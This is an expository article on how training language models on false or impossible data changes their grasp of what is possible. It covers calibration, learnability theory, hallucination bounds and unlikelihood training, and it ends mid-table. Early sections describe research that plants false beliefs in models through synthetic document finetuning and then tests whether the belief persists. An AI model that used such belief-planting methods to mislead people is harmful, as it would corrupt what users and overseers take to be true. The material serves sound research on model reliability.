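# How training on false or impossible data changes a model's sense of what is possible

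## What a sense of the possible is and how it is measured

Impossible-world data is training data that deliberately contradicts how the world is or could be, such as machine-written news reports of events that never happened, wrong answers, and videos of a ball rolling through a wall. Researchers use it to plant a false belief in a model and observe how the model then behaves, to train a model to reject mistakes, or to supply cases that are rare in ordinary text and film. The training may also change how the model handles claims that don't appear in the data. The model might get better at telling what can happen from what cannot, and its confidence might match its accuracy more closely, or it might just learn to state falsehoods confidently.

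Training a model on a false fact can weaken its ability to tell real things from invented ones, even when they are unrelated to that fact. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters. Each copy was trained on 10,000 machine-written documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated one false fact as true. The researchers then asked about unrelated things, some real and some invented. For orrenite, an invented mineral, the prompt was "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", and they measured the probability the model gave to "real" relative to "fictional". The gap between the average for real things and the average for invented ones, which would be 1 if a model separated them perfectly, was smaller in the copies than in the original model. Scores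 on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so such tests can evidently miss this loss, and finding it requires measuring it directly.

### Probabilities of sentences and probabilities of events

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training computes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 when P is 0.5 and about 4.6 when P is 0.01. Training then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this process over billions or trillions of tokens. The procedure doesn't check whether the text is true, so it adjusts the parameters for a false sentence in the same way as for a true one.

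Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. This is the probability that those words will appear, which differs from the probability that the event they describe will happen. Long sentences and rare words lower it whatever they describe. People also choose which events to write about for reasons other than frequency, and they rarely report that a commuter arrived home safely. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason why it is hard to learn about events from text alone. If a model has a sense of the possible, it must have learned it from text that is skewed in this way and already includes a great deal of fiction.

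A sense of the possible includes distinguishing between what is false, improbable, impossible, fictional and counterfactual. "New York City is the capital of Canada" is false, but it could be true without violating any law of nature. Chilling a drink with snow is possible but improbable. Chilling a drink with fire is impossible because it would violate physics. Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter novels, is fictional, but some statements about it are correct as statements about the novels. A counterfactual describes what would be true if something were different, for example that a cake would not have baked if the cook had put it in the freezer. That counterfactual is true and involves nothing impossible.

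Drawing these distinctions requires different kinds of knowledge. To reject New York as the Canadian capital, a model needs one stored fact. To reject fire as a coolant, it needs more general knowledge of how heat works, which should also apply to drinks and fires that no training text mentions. Many experiments with false data test only stored facts, so their results don't necessarily apply to the general ability.

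### How impossible-world data enters training

The same false sentence can have opposite effects on a model, depending on how training uses it. An example is "Light travels slower than sound in air", one of the false facts in Sutradhar and Roger's collection.

A developer can train the model to imitate a sentence as true. The loss is the ordinary −log P, and training raises the probability of the sentence and of text that agrees with it. Synthetic document finetuning does this by training the model further on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim.

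A developer can instead train the model to imitate the sentence after a mark, such as a tag or a warning. The loss becomes −log P(sentence | mark), so the model learns what to write when the mark is present. Whether it learns anything about the unmarked case depends on the rest of the data. The mark need not mean "false". Sutradhar and Roger put each document's claim in a tag before the document, and they included some true claims so that the tag would not signal falsehood.

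Training can also penalise a false sentence as wrong. The loss then grows as the model gives the sentence more probability, either on its own or relative to a correct sentence. The data is still false, but the model is not learning to write it. The argument that false data must teach fabrication therefore applies most directly to training a model to imitate false sentences that aren't marked as false, and it needs extra steps to cover penalised examples.

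### The measures

The most common test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so neither length nor vocabulary can explain a difference in their probabilities. A model passes if it gives the first sentence more probability, which it would do 50% of the time by chance.

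A closely related measure is surprise at a violated expectation. Researchers give the model a beginning, p, and calculate the surprisal of a continuation, c, as −log P(c | p). A continuation with probability 0.2 has a surprisal of about 1.6, and one with probability 0.0001 has a surprisal of about 9.2. If a model's surprisal rises when an event breaks a rule, the model has learned the rule in some form. The same reasoning applies to video models, with prediction error in place of surprisal.

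A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations distinguish possible sentences from impossible ones. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model produces as it processes a sentence. A researcher fits the probe to the activations for sentences already labelled possible or impossible, then tries it on new sentences. If it classifies them correctly, the distinction is present in the activations in an accessible form, but this does not establish that the model uses it when it writes.

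The hallucination rate measures how often a model, answering in ordinary language, presents a false or unsupported statement as fact. The figure depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines to answer 10. Its rate is 30% of all questions, but 75% of the questions it did not get right. A model that declines every question scores zero on either count, so the rate is of little use without the number of correct answers.

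A model may repeat a planted falsehood when asked about it but ignore it everywhere else, so testing for it takes more than one question. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog therefore check whether the claim appears in the model's reasoning about related matters, whether the model maintains it when challenged, and whether the activations resemble those for genuine knowledge.

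Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Suppose a model holds 100 claims at 90% confidence and 70 of them are true. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error extends this to a full set of answers by sorting them into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

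ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

If the test contains only these 100 claims, the error is 0.20. If it also contains 100 claims that the model holds at 60% confidence, and 60 of those are true, the error falls to 0.10, because confidence matches accuracy for half the claims. Researchers often also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The Brier score for the first 100 claims is 0.25. It would have been 0.21 if the model had held them at 70%.

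Discrimination is a model's ability to rank true or possible cases above false or impossible ones, regardless of its confidence in each. It is separate from calibration. For example, a model might judge 50 possible events and 50 impossible ones, and give each possible event a 95% chance of being possible and each impossible event an 85% chance. It ranks the events perfectly, because every possible event scores higher than every impossible one. But its calibration error is 0.45, largely because it is 85% confident in 50 false claims. A second model that answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated on this set but has no discrimination.

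A reader might object that the two failures are not equally serious, and the objection has some merit. Setting a cut-off at 90% would make all of the first model's verdicts correct, but no rescaling can help the second model.

The same caution applies to the orrenite experiment. A narrower gap between average probabilities could mean that the ranking broke down, or only that the probabilities moved closer together.

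### What models can do without special training

Models acquire some of this ability from ordinary text. Kauf and colleagues tested five language models released between 2018 and 2023, scoring each sentence by its probability or a close equivalent. In their main set of 128 sentence pairs, swapping the roles made the event impossible in most cases (a laptop buying a teacher, for example). Another 129 pairs involved two people, so the swap only made the event unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy" against "The boy tutored the nanny"). The models scored the more plausible sentence higher in 93% to 98% of the impossible pairs and 74% to 84% of the unlikely ones, where averaged human ratings reached 95%. The human score on the impossible pairs was 100%, partly because Kauf and colleagues had excluded participants who did not rate the impossible sentences clearly lower.

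Models do much worse when the impossible event is compared with a strange but possible one, rather than with an ordinary one as in those pairs. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) used sentences such as "The cure for the disease was discovered by the…", with endings that varied in whether they were possible and whether they suited the topic. When the possible ending suited the topic and the impossible one didn't, as with "doctor" and "stamp", the models were right at least 95% of the time. When the impossible ending suited the topic and the possible one didn't, as with "medication" and "guest", they were right in only 17% to 43% of the 154 English pairs, well below chance. Results in Mandarin were similar. Neither larger models nor longer training improved results on this comparison. Sentence probability seems to depend on the topic at least as much as on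 whether the event is possible. The usual minimal pairs don't show this because the possible ending normally suits the topic better too.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, drew finer distinctions. They wrote 70 event descriptions, each with a probable, an improbable, an impossible and an inconceivable ending. An inconceivable event makes no sense even in a world with different laws of nature. They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions and another 50 to rate how likely each event was, from 0 to 100.

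| Category | "Chilling a drink using…" | People who chose the intended category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

People distinguished the impossible from the inconceivable fairly well, even though they rated both as having almost no chance of happening. Their category judgments must therefore rest on something besides perceived likelihood. The middle rows also show that human judgments are an imprecise standard, since over a third of responses called the improbable events probable.

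In five language models, from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose in the expected order from probable to improbable, impossible and inconceivable. A baseline that only counted word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate these four categories, which is good evidence that the models had learned more than which words occur together. When Hu and colleagues followed one model through its training, the distinction between improbable and impossible appeared later than the others. This distinction matters most for impossible-world data, and it appears to be the hardest to learn.

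Probes help explain why sentence probabilities look good in one study and bad in another. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of sentences from different categories, subtracted the activations of one from those of the other, and averaged the differences. This gave them a direction in the model's activations, for example from impossible to probable. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction. In models of at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability at every distinction tested. The directions also worked on the kind of sentence that probability had misclassified, where the impossible word suits the topic and the possible one does not.

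In one example, 5% of people judged the event in "Someone is about to clean a cloud" possible. A predictor built on one model's internal directions gave 9%, and a predictor built on its sentence probabilities gave 57%. The internal directions were less accurate for staying awake for five years, giving 25% when again only 5% of people judged it possible. Lepori and colleagues also added the directions to two models' activations during writing and got stranger sentences. This suggests that the directions affect behaviour, but many of the outputs were muddled and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

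So a model can contain the information even when its output probabilities don't reflect it. Researchers who find a change after training on false data should check whether the internal information or the output probabilities changed. The studies also use different terms. Lepori and colleagues class a laptop buying a teacher as inconceivable, whereas Kauf and colleagues call it impossible. High scores on such sentences may mostly reflect a coarse rule about which nouns can act, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model can tell that a cake will not bake in a freezer. All four studies used open models from 2018 to 2024, and none of them sets a limit on what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

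### Calibration before and after further training

Models that have only learned to predict text are often well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions and right on 60% of them. Lowering the probability of its top answer whenever its confidence is 70% would reduce its loss. Because training works by reducing loss, it is unlikely to miss such an easy improvement. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no easy improvement of this kind remains. The claim that real training reaches that state is only partly proved and rests more on experiment.

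Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by sampling many answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, and so did having the model reason step by step before answering. The researchers expect step-by-step reasoning to have this effect because a model cannot predict which answer it will reach before it has done the reasoning.

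According to this explanation, training pulls a model's confidence into line with the text it is trained on, which may not match the world. If a large part of that text treats a false claim as settled, as impossible-world data can, the process that calibrates the model to the text can also make it badly calibrated to reality.

Training can also damage calibration when nobody has added falsehoods to the data. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13.1. Using the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of error, bringing the total increase to about 0.16, from 0.06 to 0.22. The models were also more confident in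 an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Two experiments that word their confidence questions differently may therefore give different results for reasons unrelated to the training data.

Instruction-tuning changes many things at once, but plain finetuning on correct answers can also worsen calibration. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed image classifiers and a language model, Llama3-8B, through training. Calibration error reached its lowest point early and then climbed, while accuracy improved only slightly. The usual loss treats the labelled answer as certain, so it keeps pushing confidence towards 100% even on examples where doubt is reasonable. In one image classifier that the paper examined closely, examples that had looked uncertain early in training ended up with nearly the same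 confidence as the easy ones.

An experiment on impossible-world data therefore needs a second model, trained for just as long on true data. Suppose calibration error is 0.05 before training and 0.15 after training on false documents. If the model trained on true documents ends at 0.14, falsehood accounts for only 0.01 of the rise, and further training accounts for the rest. The control can also reveal a good result that a before-and-after comparison would miss. If false data leaves calibration error unchanged but true data raises it, the model trained on false data is the better calibrated of the two.

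The two training sets should match in size, style and subject, and the training settings should match too. One setting that matters is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. When Sutradhar and Roger raised it, their models began to act on tagged false claims even after the tag was gone. Their dataset pairs every false fact with a true counterpart, so it could be used to build a matched control.

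## Theory: what can be learned from counterexamples

A learner that sees only valid examples can fail to work out what is valid, even with unlimited time and memory. Mark Gold proved this in 1967, in a mathematical model of language learning. A language in his model is a set of strings, so the proof applies equally to grammatical sentences, true statements and descriptions of possible events.

The learner starts with a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It sees strings from the target one at a time, in any order and perhaps with repeats, and every string in the target turns up eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate is the target and gets no feedback. It identifies the target "in the limit" if, from some point on, it always names the right candidate.

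In the standard hard case, the strings are numbers and the candidates are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all positive whole numbers. Suppose a learner can identify every finite candidate. An adversary shows it the number 1 repeatedly. This is a valid presentation of {1}, so the learner must eventually name {1}. The adversary then shows 2 until the learner names {1, 2}, then 3 until it names {1, 2, 3}, and so on forever. Every number appears in the full sequence, so the target is the set of all positive whole numbers. But the learner keeps going back to finite sets and never settles on that target, so no learner can identify all the candidates.

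The difficulty comes from guesses that are too broad. If the target is {1, …, 7} and the learner guesses the set of all numbers, no valid example will contradict that guess. Similarly, a theory in which both ice and fire chill drinks fits every true report of a drink chilled with ice.

One counterexample is enough to fix this. If someone tells the learner that 8 is not in the target, every candidate containing 8 is ruled out, including the set of all numbers. Seven candidates remain, and the learner can name the one that ends at the largest number it has seen. Gold showed that labels help with any countable collection of candidates, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, if the learner eventually sees every string, valid or not, with a correct label. At each step, the learner can name the lowest-numbered candidate that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate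 numbered lower than the target disagrees with the target about some string, and is ruled out when that string appears.

Valid examples alone are sometimes enough. If candidate i is the set of multiples of i, the learner can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen and guess the multiples of that divisor. The guess is correct once i itself has appeared. In 1980 Dana Angluin proved that this kind of learning is possible exactly when every candidate has a finite "telltale" set that some procedure can list. A candidate's telltale is a set of its members that no smaller candidate inside that candidate fully contains. The set {6} is a telltale for the multiples of 6. In Gold's hard case, the set of all numbers has no telltale, because any finite set of numbers with largest member m also fits inside the smaller candidate {1, …, m}.

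### Writing valid strings and detecting invalid ones

Writing valid strings is much easier than identifying the language they come from. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) required only that an algorithm eventually produce nothing but new strings from the target language. They proved that a single algorithm can do this from valid examples alone, for every countable collection of infinite languages.

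A small change to Gold's example shows why. If every candidate also contains all the negative whole numbers, identification remains impossible, for essentially the same reason, but a generator can output a new negative number each time and never make a mistake. The drawback is that it never outputs a new positive number. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm can have a similar limitation. At first it generates too broadly and makes errors, and later it may generate from an ever narrower part of the target.

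Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that some sacrifice of this kind is unavoidable. They call a generator consistent if it can output only valid, unseen strings, and say it has breadth if it can output all of them. For a countable collection that no learner can identify, no generator that writes token by token can achieve both, however much data it gets. Their proof uses the generator as a source of counterexamples. Multiplying the probabilities of a string's tokens shows whether such a generator could output it. If the generator were consistent and had breadth, any unseen string it could not output would be invalid. Every string could therefore be labeled correctly, and Gold's method could use the labels to identify the target, which contradicts the assumption that no learner can. Later work extended the impossibility result to other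 kinds of generator.

Kalavasis and colleagues showed that labelled counterexamples remove the conflict between consistency and breadth. Both become achievable at once for every countable collection, and the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of examples. The examples can be random draws, but every string must have some chance of appearing and every label must be right.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that checking another model's output is as hard as identification. Their detector is given valid strings from the target and can check whether the model would output any particular string. It must eventually settle on the correct answer about whether the model ever outputs an invalid string. A model that can output every positive number, for example, never hallucinates if the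 target is the set of all positive numbers, but does if the target is finite. Gold's adversary defeats this detector too, by showing 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then 2 until it reports one again, and so on.

The general proof turns a detector into an identifier. The learner runs the detector on each candidate as though that candidate were a model's output. The detector flags the candidates that are too broad, and these are the ones that valid examples cannot rule out. (Karbasi and colleagues offer the sets of multiples described above as a case where detection is impossible. This is a mistake, since a learner can identify them, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

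With a correctly labelled list of all strings, detection is always possible. The detector checks each string labelled "invalid" and reports an error if the model would output it. If the model can make an error, such a string will eventually come up. But this detector doesn't generalise, because it identifies an error only after someone has labelled that exact string. It can also never confirm that the model is free of errors. Karbasi and colleagues take their results as support for training on expert feedback. The impossibility result suggests that correct examples alone may not be enough, but the positive result gives little reason to expect that a detector trained on some errors will recognise others.

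### Allowing a few errors

A generator is consistent only if it has no chance of producing an invalid string. Almost every real language model gives some probability to every string, so almost none are consistent. Work from 2026 addresses how often errors must occur.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines the hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which the generator's output is wrong. It proves that for every rate above zero, say 10%, there is a collection of languages on which some algorithm achieves that rate and none can do better. These collections are all uncountable, since countable ones need only finitely many errors. The languages that computer programs can recognise are countable, so it is unclear how much this result matters for what real models have to learn.

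Allowing errors can also help a generator cover more of the target language. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, let a generator keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become ever rarer. For example, a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes 10 errors in its first 1,024 steps and 20 in its first 1,048,576. Their algorithm mixes safe outputs with increasingly rare exploratory ones. If the examples only ever reveal a tenth of the target language, the best known guarantee without continuing errors is that the generator covers a twentieth of the language, while with exploration it covers at least nine tenths.

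The total number of errors can be small even without labels. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes when there are N candidate languages, so at most 9 for 1,000 candidates. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. At each step, the algorithm outputs the unseen string for which the candidates containing it have the most total weight, and then sees a valid example. It discards the candidates that lack the example and doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that lacks the string it just output. Every mistake therefore doubles the weight of the true language. Since the total weight never exceeds N, the algorithm can make at most log₂ N mistakes.

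A model might therefore have a very low hallucination rate and still be unable to recognise an invalid string. This is a reason to measure hallucination and recognition separately in experiments on impossible-world data.

### From a complete list to a real sample

The positive theorems assume that every string will eventually appear with a correct label, and no dataset comes close to this. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 20 tokens. A trillion labelled strings would cover one in 10⁸⁸ of them.

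With so few labels, the choice of which strings to label matters a great deal. In Gold's example, learning that 8 is invalid leaves 7 candidates, while learning that 1,000,000 is invalid leaves 999,999. Learning that 0 is invalid rules out nothing, because no candidate contains it. Counterexamples close to the boundary are the most informative in this example. Training on near misses, which are wrong examples that differ from right ones in a small but decisive way, relies on a similar idea. Wrong labels can also mislead a learner. If the target is {1, …, 7} and someone marks 5 as invalid, a learner that treats every label as correct permanently discards the right answer. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many counterexamples a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong.

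However, when the examples are real samples rather than chosen by Gold's adversary, their frequency can stand in for counterexamples. Suppose a learner knows that its examples are random draws from {1, …, n}, with every number equally likely. If n were 8, the chance of seeing no 8 in 100 draws would be about 1 in 600,000, so a learner that sees none can safely conclude that 8 is invalid. *PAC Learning to Sample* (Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis, 2026) studies a similar setting, where the examples are uniform draws from the valid strings of a fixed length. The learner only has to get close to the right distribution, with high probability. Ignoring computing time, it can do this from a finite number of valid examples. That number grows with a standard measure of how complicated the candidates are.

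The assumption about frequencies is essential. Angluin showed that when examples are drawn at random from an unknown distribution, identification remains impossible wherever it was impossible without random draws. Ordinary text is closer to this case because its selection of events is skewed. The absence of snow-chilled drinks from a model's training text is only weak evidence that nobody could chill a drink with snow.

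### What imitation does with false examples

Counterexamples help the learners above because they carry labels. In imitation, an unlabelled false document counts the same as a true one. Suppose 1,000 documents describe the outcome of the same event in the same context, 900 of them truthfully and 100 falsely. If the model gives probability r to the false outcome, its average loss is

−0.9 log(1 − r) − 0.1 log r

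The derivative is zero when 0.9 ÷ (1 − r) = 0.1 ÷ r, so the best-fitting model gives the false outcome a probability of r = 0.1. Its probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the text, and it still ranks the true outcome first. The ranking reverses once false documents outnumber true ones. Synthetic document finetuning can easily have this effect. With 10,000 documents asserting a false claim and 100 denying it, the best-fitting model would give the claim a probability of about 99%.

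Now suppose that each of the 100 false documents begins with a mark. The model can learn separate probabilities for text with and without the mark. After the mark, the false outcome gets 100%. Without it, the false outcome gets 0%, because all 900 unmarked documents are true. If 20 of the false documents lack the mark, the unmarked group contains 920 documents, 20 of them false, and the false outcome's probability without the mark rises to 20 ÷ 920, or about 2.2%.

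| Training documents | Probability of the false outcome, no mark | Probability of the false outcome, after the mark |
|---|---|---|
| 900 true, 100 false, no marks | 10% | – |
| 900 true, 100 false, all 100 marked | 0% | 100% |
| 900 true, 100 false, 80 marked | 2.2% | 100% |
| 900 true, false ones deleted | 0% | – |

In this calculation, perfectly marking the false documents gives the same result for unmarked text as deleting them. If a model trained with marked falsehoods judges unmarked text better than one trained without them, the improvement must come from something the calculation leaves out, such as what the model learns about falsehoods in general. The calculation also assumes that a model can keep marked and unmarked text entirely separate. Real models use the same parameters for both, so marked claims may affect how they judge unmarked text, and only experiments can show how much.

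### What training against negatives constrains

Noise-contrastive estimation uses false examples as negatives. The model gives each string a score, and training adjusts the scores so that they separate real strings from negatives that a developer has generated by some known process. Let p(x) be the probability of string x in the real data and q(x) its probability among the negatives, with k negatives for every real example. Let D(x) be the probability that the model assigns to x being real. The expected loss per real example is

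−Σ [p(x) log D(x) + k q(x) log(1 − D(x))]

Each string has its own term in the sum, so an unrestricted model can minimise the terms one by one. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(x) ÷ D(x) = k q(x) ÷ (1 − D(x)), and hence

D*(x) = p(x) ÷ (p(x) + k q(x))

The method computes D(x) from the model's score m(x), as m(x) ÷ (m(x) + k q(x)). Wherever negatives occur, then, the best score is m(x) = p(x), the true probability of the string in the real data. With some invented probabilities for ways of chilling a drink, and one negative per real example, the optimum looks like this:

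| Ending | Real data, p | Negatives, q | Best D | Best score, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.020 |
| snow | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| fire | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| lava | 0 | 0 | anything | anything |

Lava appears in neither set, so its term in the loss is zero whatever the model does. Training constrains D only where real data or negatives occur, and even there it may not determine the score. If a string occurs in the real data but never among the negatives, any positive score gives D = 1, so the classification is correct but the score could be almost anything.

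The row for snow shows another problem. Snow is a possible way to chill a drink, but the best classifier gives it only a 20% chance of being real because it is more common among the negatives than in the data. D measures how typical a string is of the real data relative to the negatives, not whether the event is possible. D also depends on the ratio of negatives to real examples. With ten negatives per real example, D for ice falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. Anyone who reads D as the model's confidence that something could happen has to correct for this.

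A single counterexample did far more in Gold's example, where it eliminated infinitely many candidates because the list was restricted so that any set containing 9 also contained 8. The unrestricted model here has no such structure, so it learns nothing about lava from fire. A real neural network is somewhere in between. It will extend what it learned about fire to some other strings, but the theory can't predict which ones.

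### Why models guess

False training data is not necessary for hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, assume that every training example is valid and prove that a model fitted to the data will still make errors. They do this by turning the model into a judge of validity. The judge faces a test in which half the strings are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. It accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. This is the same verdict as D > ½ in the formula above, with one negative per real example and every error equally likely. If |V| is the number of valid strings, then

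error rate of the model's output ≥ 2 × error rate of the judge − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The last term, δ, compares the probability of an accepted string in the model's output with that in the training text. It is usually small after ordinary training, for the same reason that base models tend to be well calibrated. If the judge is wrong on 10% of the test and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of the model's output is wrong.

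According to this result, writing valid text is at least as hard as judging validity. The apparent contradiction with Kleinberg and Mullainathan comes from different requirements on the generator. Theirs may stick to a narrow set of safe strings, while Kalai and colleagues consider a model that reproduces the training distribution closely enough to keep δ small.

Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a name to a date. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) tied the rate of such errors to facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the examples state a birthday found nowhere else in the data, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The 2025 version subtracts several correction terms, which are large for small datasets. With δ at zero, they lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from about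 20% to about 8% for a million examples, and to about 18% for 100 million.

Counterexamples help little with facts like these. If a model learns that someone was not born on 3 May, 364 possible dates remain, and it has learned nothing about anyone else's birthday. False examples seem more promising for teaching general rules, such as how heat works, than for preventing invented dates and citations.

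A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answers only from a database, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Its δ would be large, because "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in the training text. But δ concerns how closely a model's output resembles its training text, so the system could still be well calibrated in the ordinary sense. The title of the 2023 paper therefore shouldn't be taken to mean that honest confidence leads to fabrication.

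Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training because of how tests are scored. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of its answer would score 0.6 points on average by answering, and even one that is 1% sure does better by guessing than by declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so the model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering and should decline.

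The arithmetic is sound, but a survey of benchmarks can't establish how much of the guessing in released models comes from scoring. That would take an experiment that trains otherwise identical models under the two scoring rules. If the argument is right, training on labelled falsehoods could make a model better at recognising doubtful answers, but withholding them would still not improve its score on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

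## Experiments that lower the probability of wrong text

A model's probabilities for the next token always add up to one, so training that makes a wrong token less likely must make other tokens more likely. Imitating a correct example raises the probability of the correct token, but penalising a wrong token doesn't specify which other tokens should become more likely. The probability might go to a better answer, a different mistake, or whatever the model already favoured. Differences in where it went explain much of the disagreement between the experiments below.

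### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training penalizes a model for giving probability to selected wrong tokens. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed a loss of −log(1 − p) for each such token, where p is the token's probability. This loss is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. The total training loss is the ordinary loss on the correct next token plus the unlikelihood loss multiplied by a chosen weight.

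The researchers designed the training to stop models from repeating themselves, without regard to whether the text was true. They trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, on Wikipedia articles. When the model continued a passage by always choosing its most probable word, 44% of the four-word sequences it produced were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. Penalising words that had already appeared in the passage, except where the repeated word was the correct one, reduced this to 28%. The researchers then had the model write its own continuations and penalised the repeated sequences in them. After 1,500 updates, duplicates had fallen to 6%, and the model still predicted the next word as accurately as one trained in the ordinary way.

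One of the paper's sample continuations shows that the penalty has little to do with whether the events described could happen. Given a passage about a basketball player's best game, the ordinary model repeatedly wrote that he had been named to the same honorary team. The model trained with the penalty avoided this repetition but described an impossible career. In its text, the player set a career high against the Minnesota Timberwolves, a professional team, and a month later was a finalist for the Naismith Award, which goes to college players.

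The same loss can penalise any tokens a developer chooses. *Don't Say That!* (Margaret Li and colleagues, 2020) applied it to dialogue replies that contradict what a speaker said earlier. In the same year, Noji and Takamura gave models ungrammatical sentences as negative examples to improve the models' syntax. Someone who already knows the grammatical rule has to write such sentences.

Wick, Silverstein and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models*, avoided that requirement by generating bad text automatically. They fitted a simple model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to real sentences. Its output was nonsense that looked right a few words at a time, such as "the organization 's desire for pork tends to lock in business long-term". As language models improved, by getting larger or training on more real text, they also gave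 this nonsense higher probability. So the researchers trained models to predict real sentences while penalising them for giving probability to the nonsense, using a loss of nearly the same form as Welleck's.

Wick and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the singular "cabinet" might mislead a model into preferring "is". For an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, the penalty reduced errors from 12.9% to 7.0% when five misleading nouns stood between subject and verb. With no misleading noun, errors rose from 0.7% to 1.2%. Wick and colleagues explain that the penalty had weakened the model's use of neighbouring words, which are a good guide to agreement in these easy sentences.

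The improvement on hard cases is real, but it rests on few sentences. Only 161 test sentences had five misleading nouns, and about 95% had none. When each error rate is weighted by the number of sentences, the total number of errors rises by about half. GPT-2, a transformer, hardly changed, as ordinary finetuning had already brought its error rate on the hardest cases to 3.1%. Most of a wrong sentence is usually right, and penalizing the whole sentence removes some of the right parts too.

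### Where the probability goes

The effect of a penalty on the other tokens follows from how a model computes probabilities. It gives each token i a score z, called a logit, and converts the scores with

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

The most direct way to suppress a wrong token c is to minimise log p꜀, which is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Differentiating with respect to the logits shows what one training step does, up to the size of the step:

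- z꜀ falls by 1 − p꜀
- every other zᵢ rises by pᵢ

For the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p꜀), the same calculation gives

- z꜀ falls by p꜀
- every other zᵢ rises by pᵢ × p꜀ ÷ (1 − p꜀)

The unlikelihood step is the log p step multiplied by p꜀ ÷ (1 − p꜀), the odds of the penalised token. Both methods therefore change the logits in the same direction but by different amounts. The unlikelihood step is 99 times smaller when the token's probability is 0.01 and 99 times larger when it is 0.99.

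Suppose a model is choosing between four tokens, the first two of which would be acceptable answers, and training penalises the last. One step of unit size has these effects:

| Token | Before | After a step on log p | After a step on unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Second acceptable answer | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Third token | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Penalised token | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.0098 |

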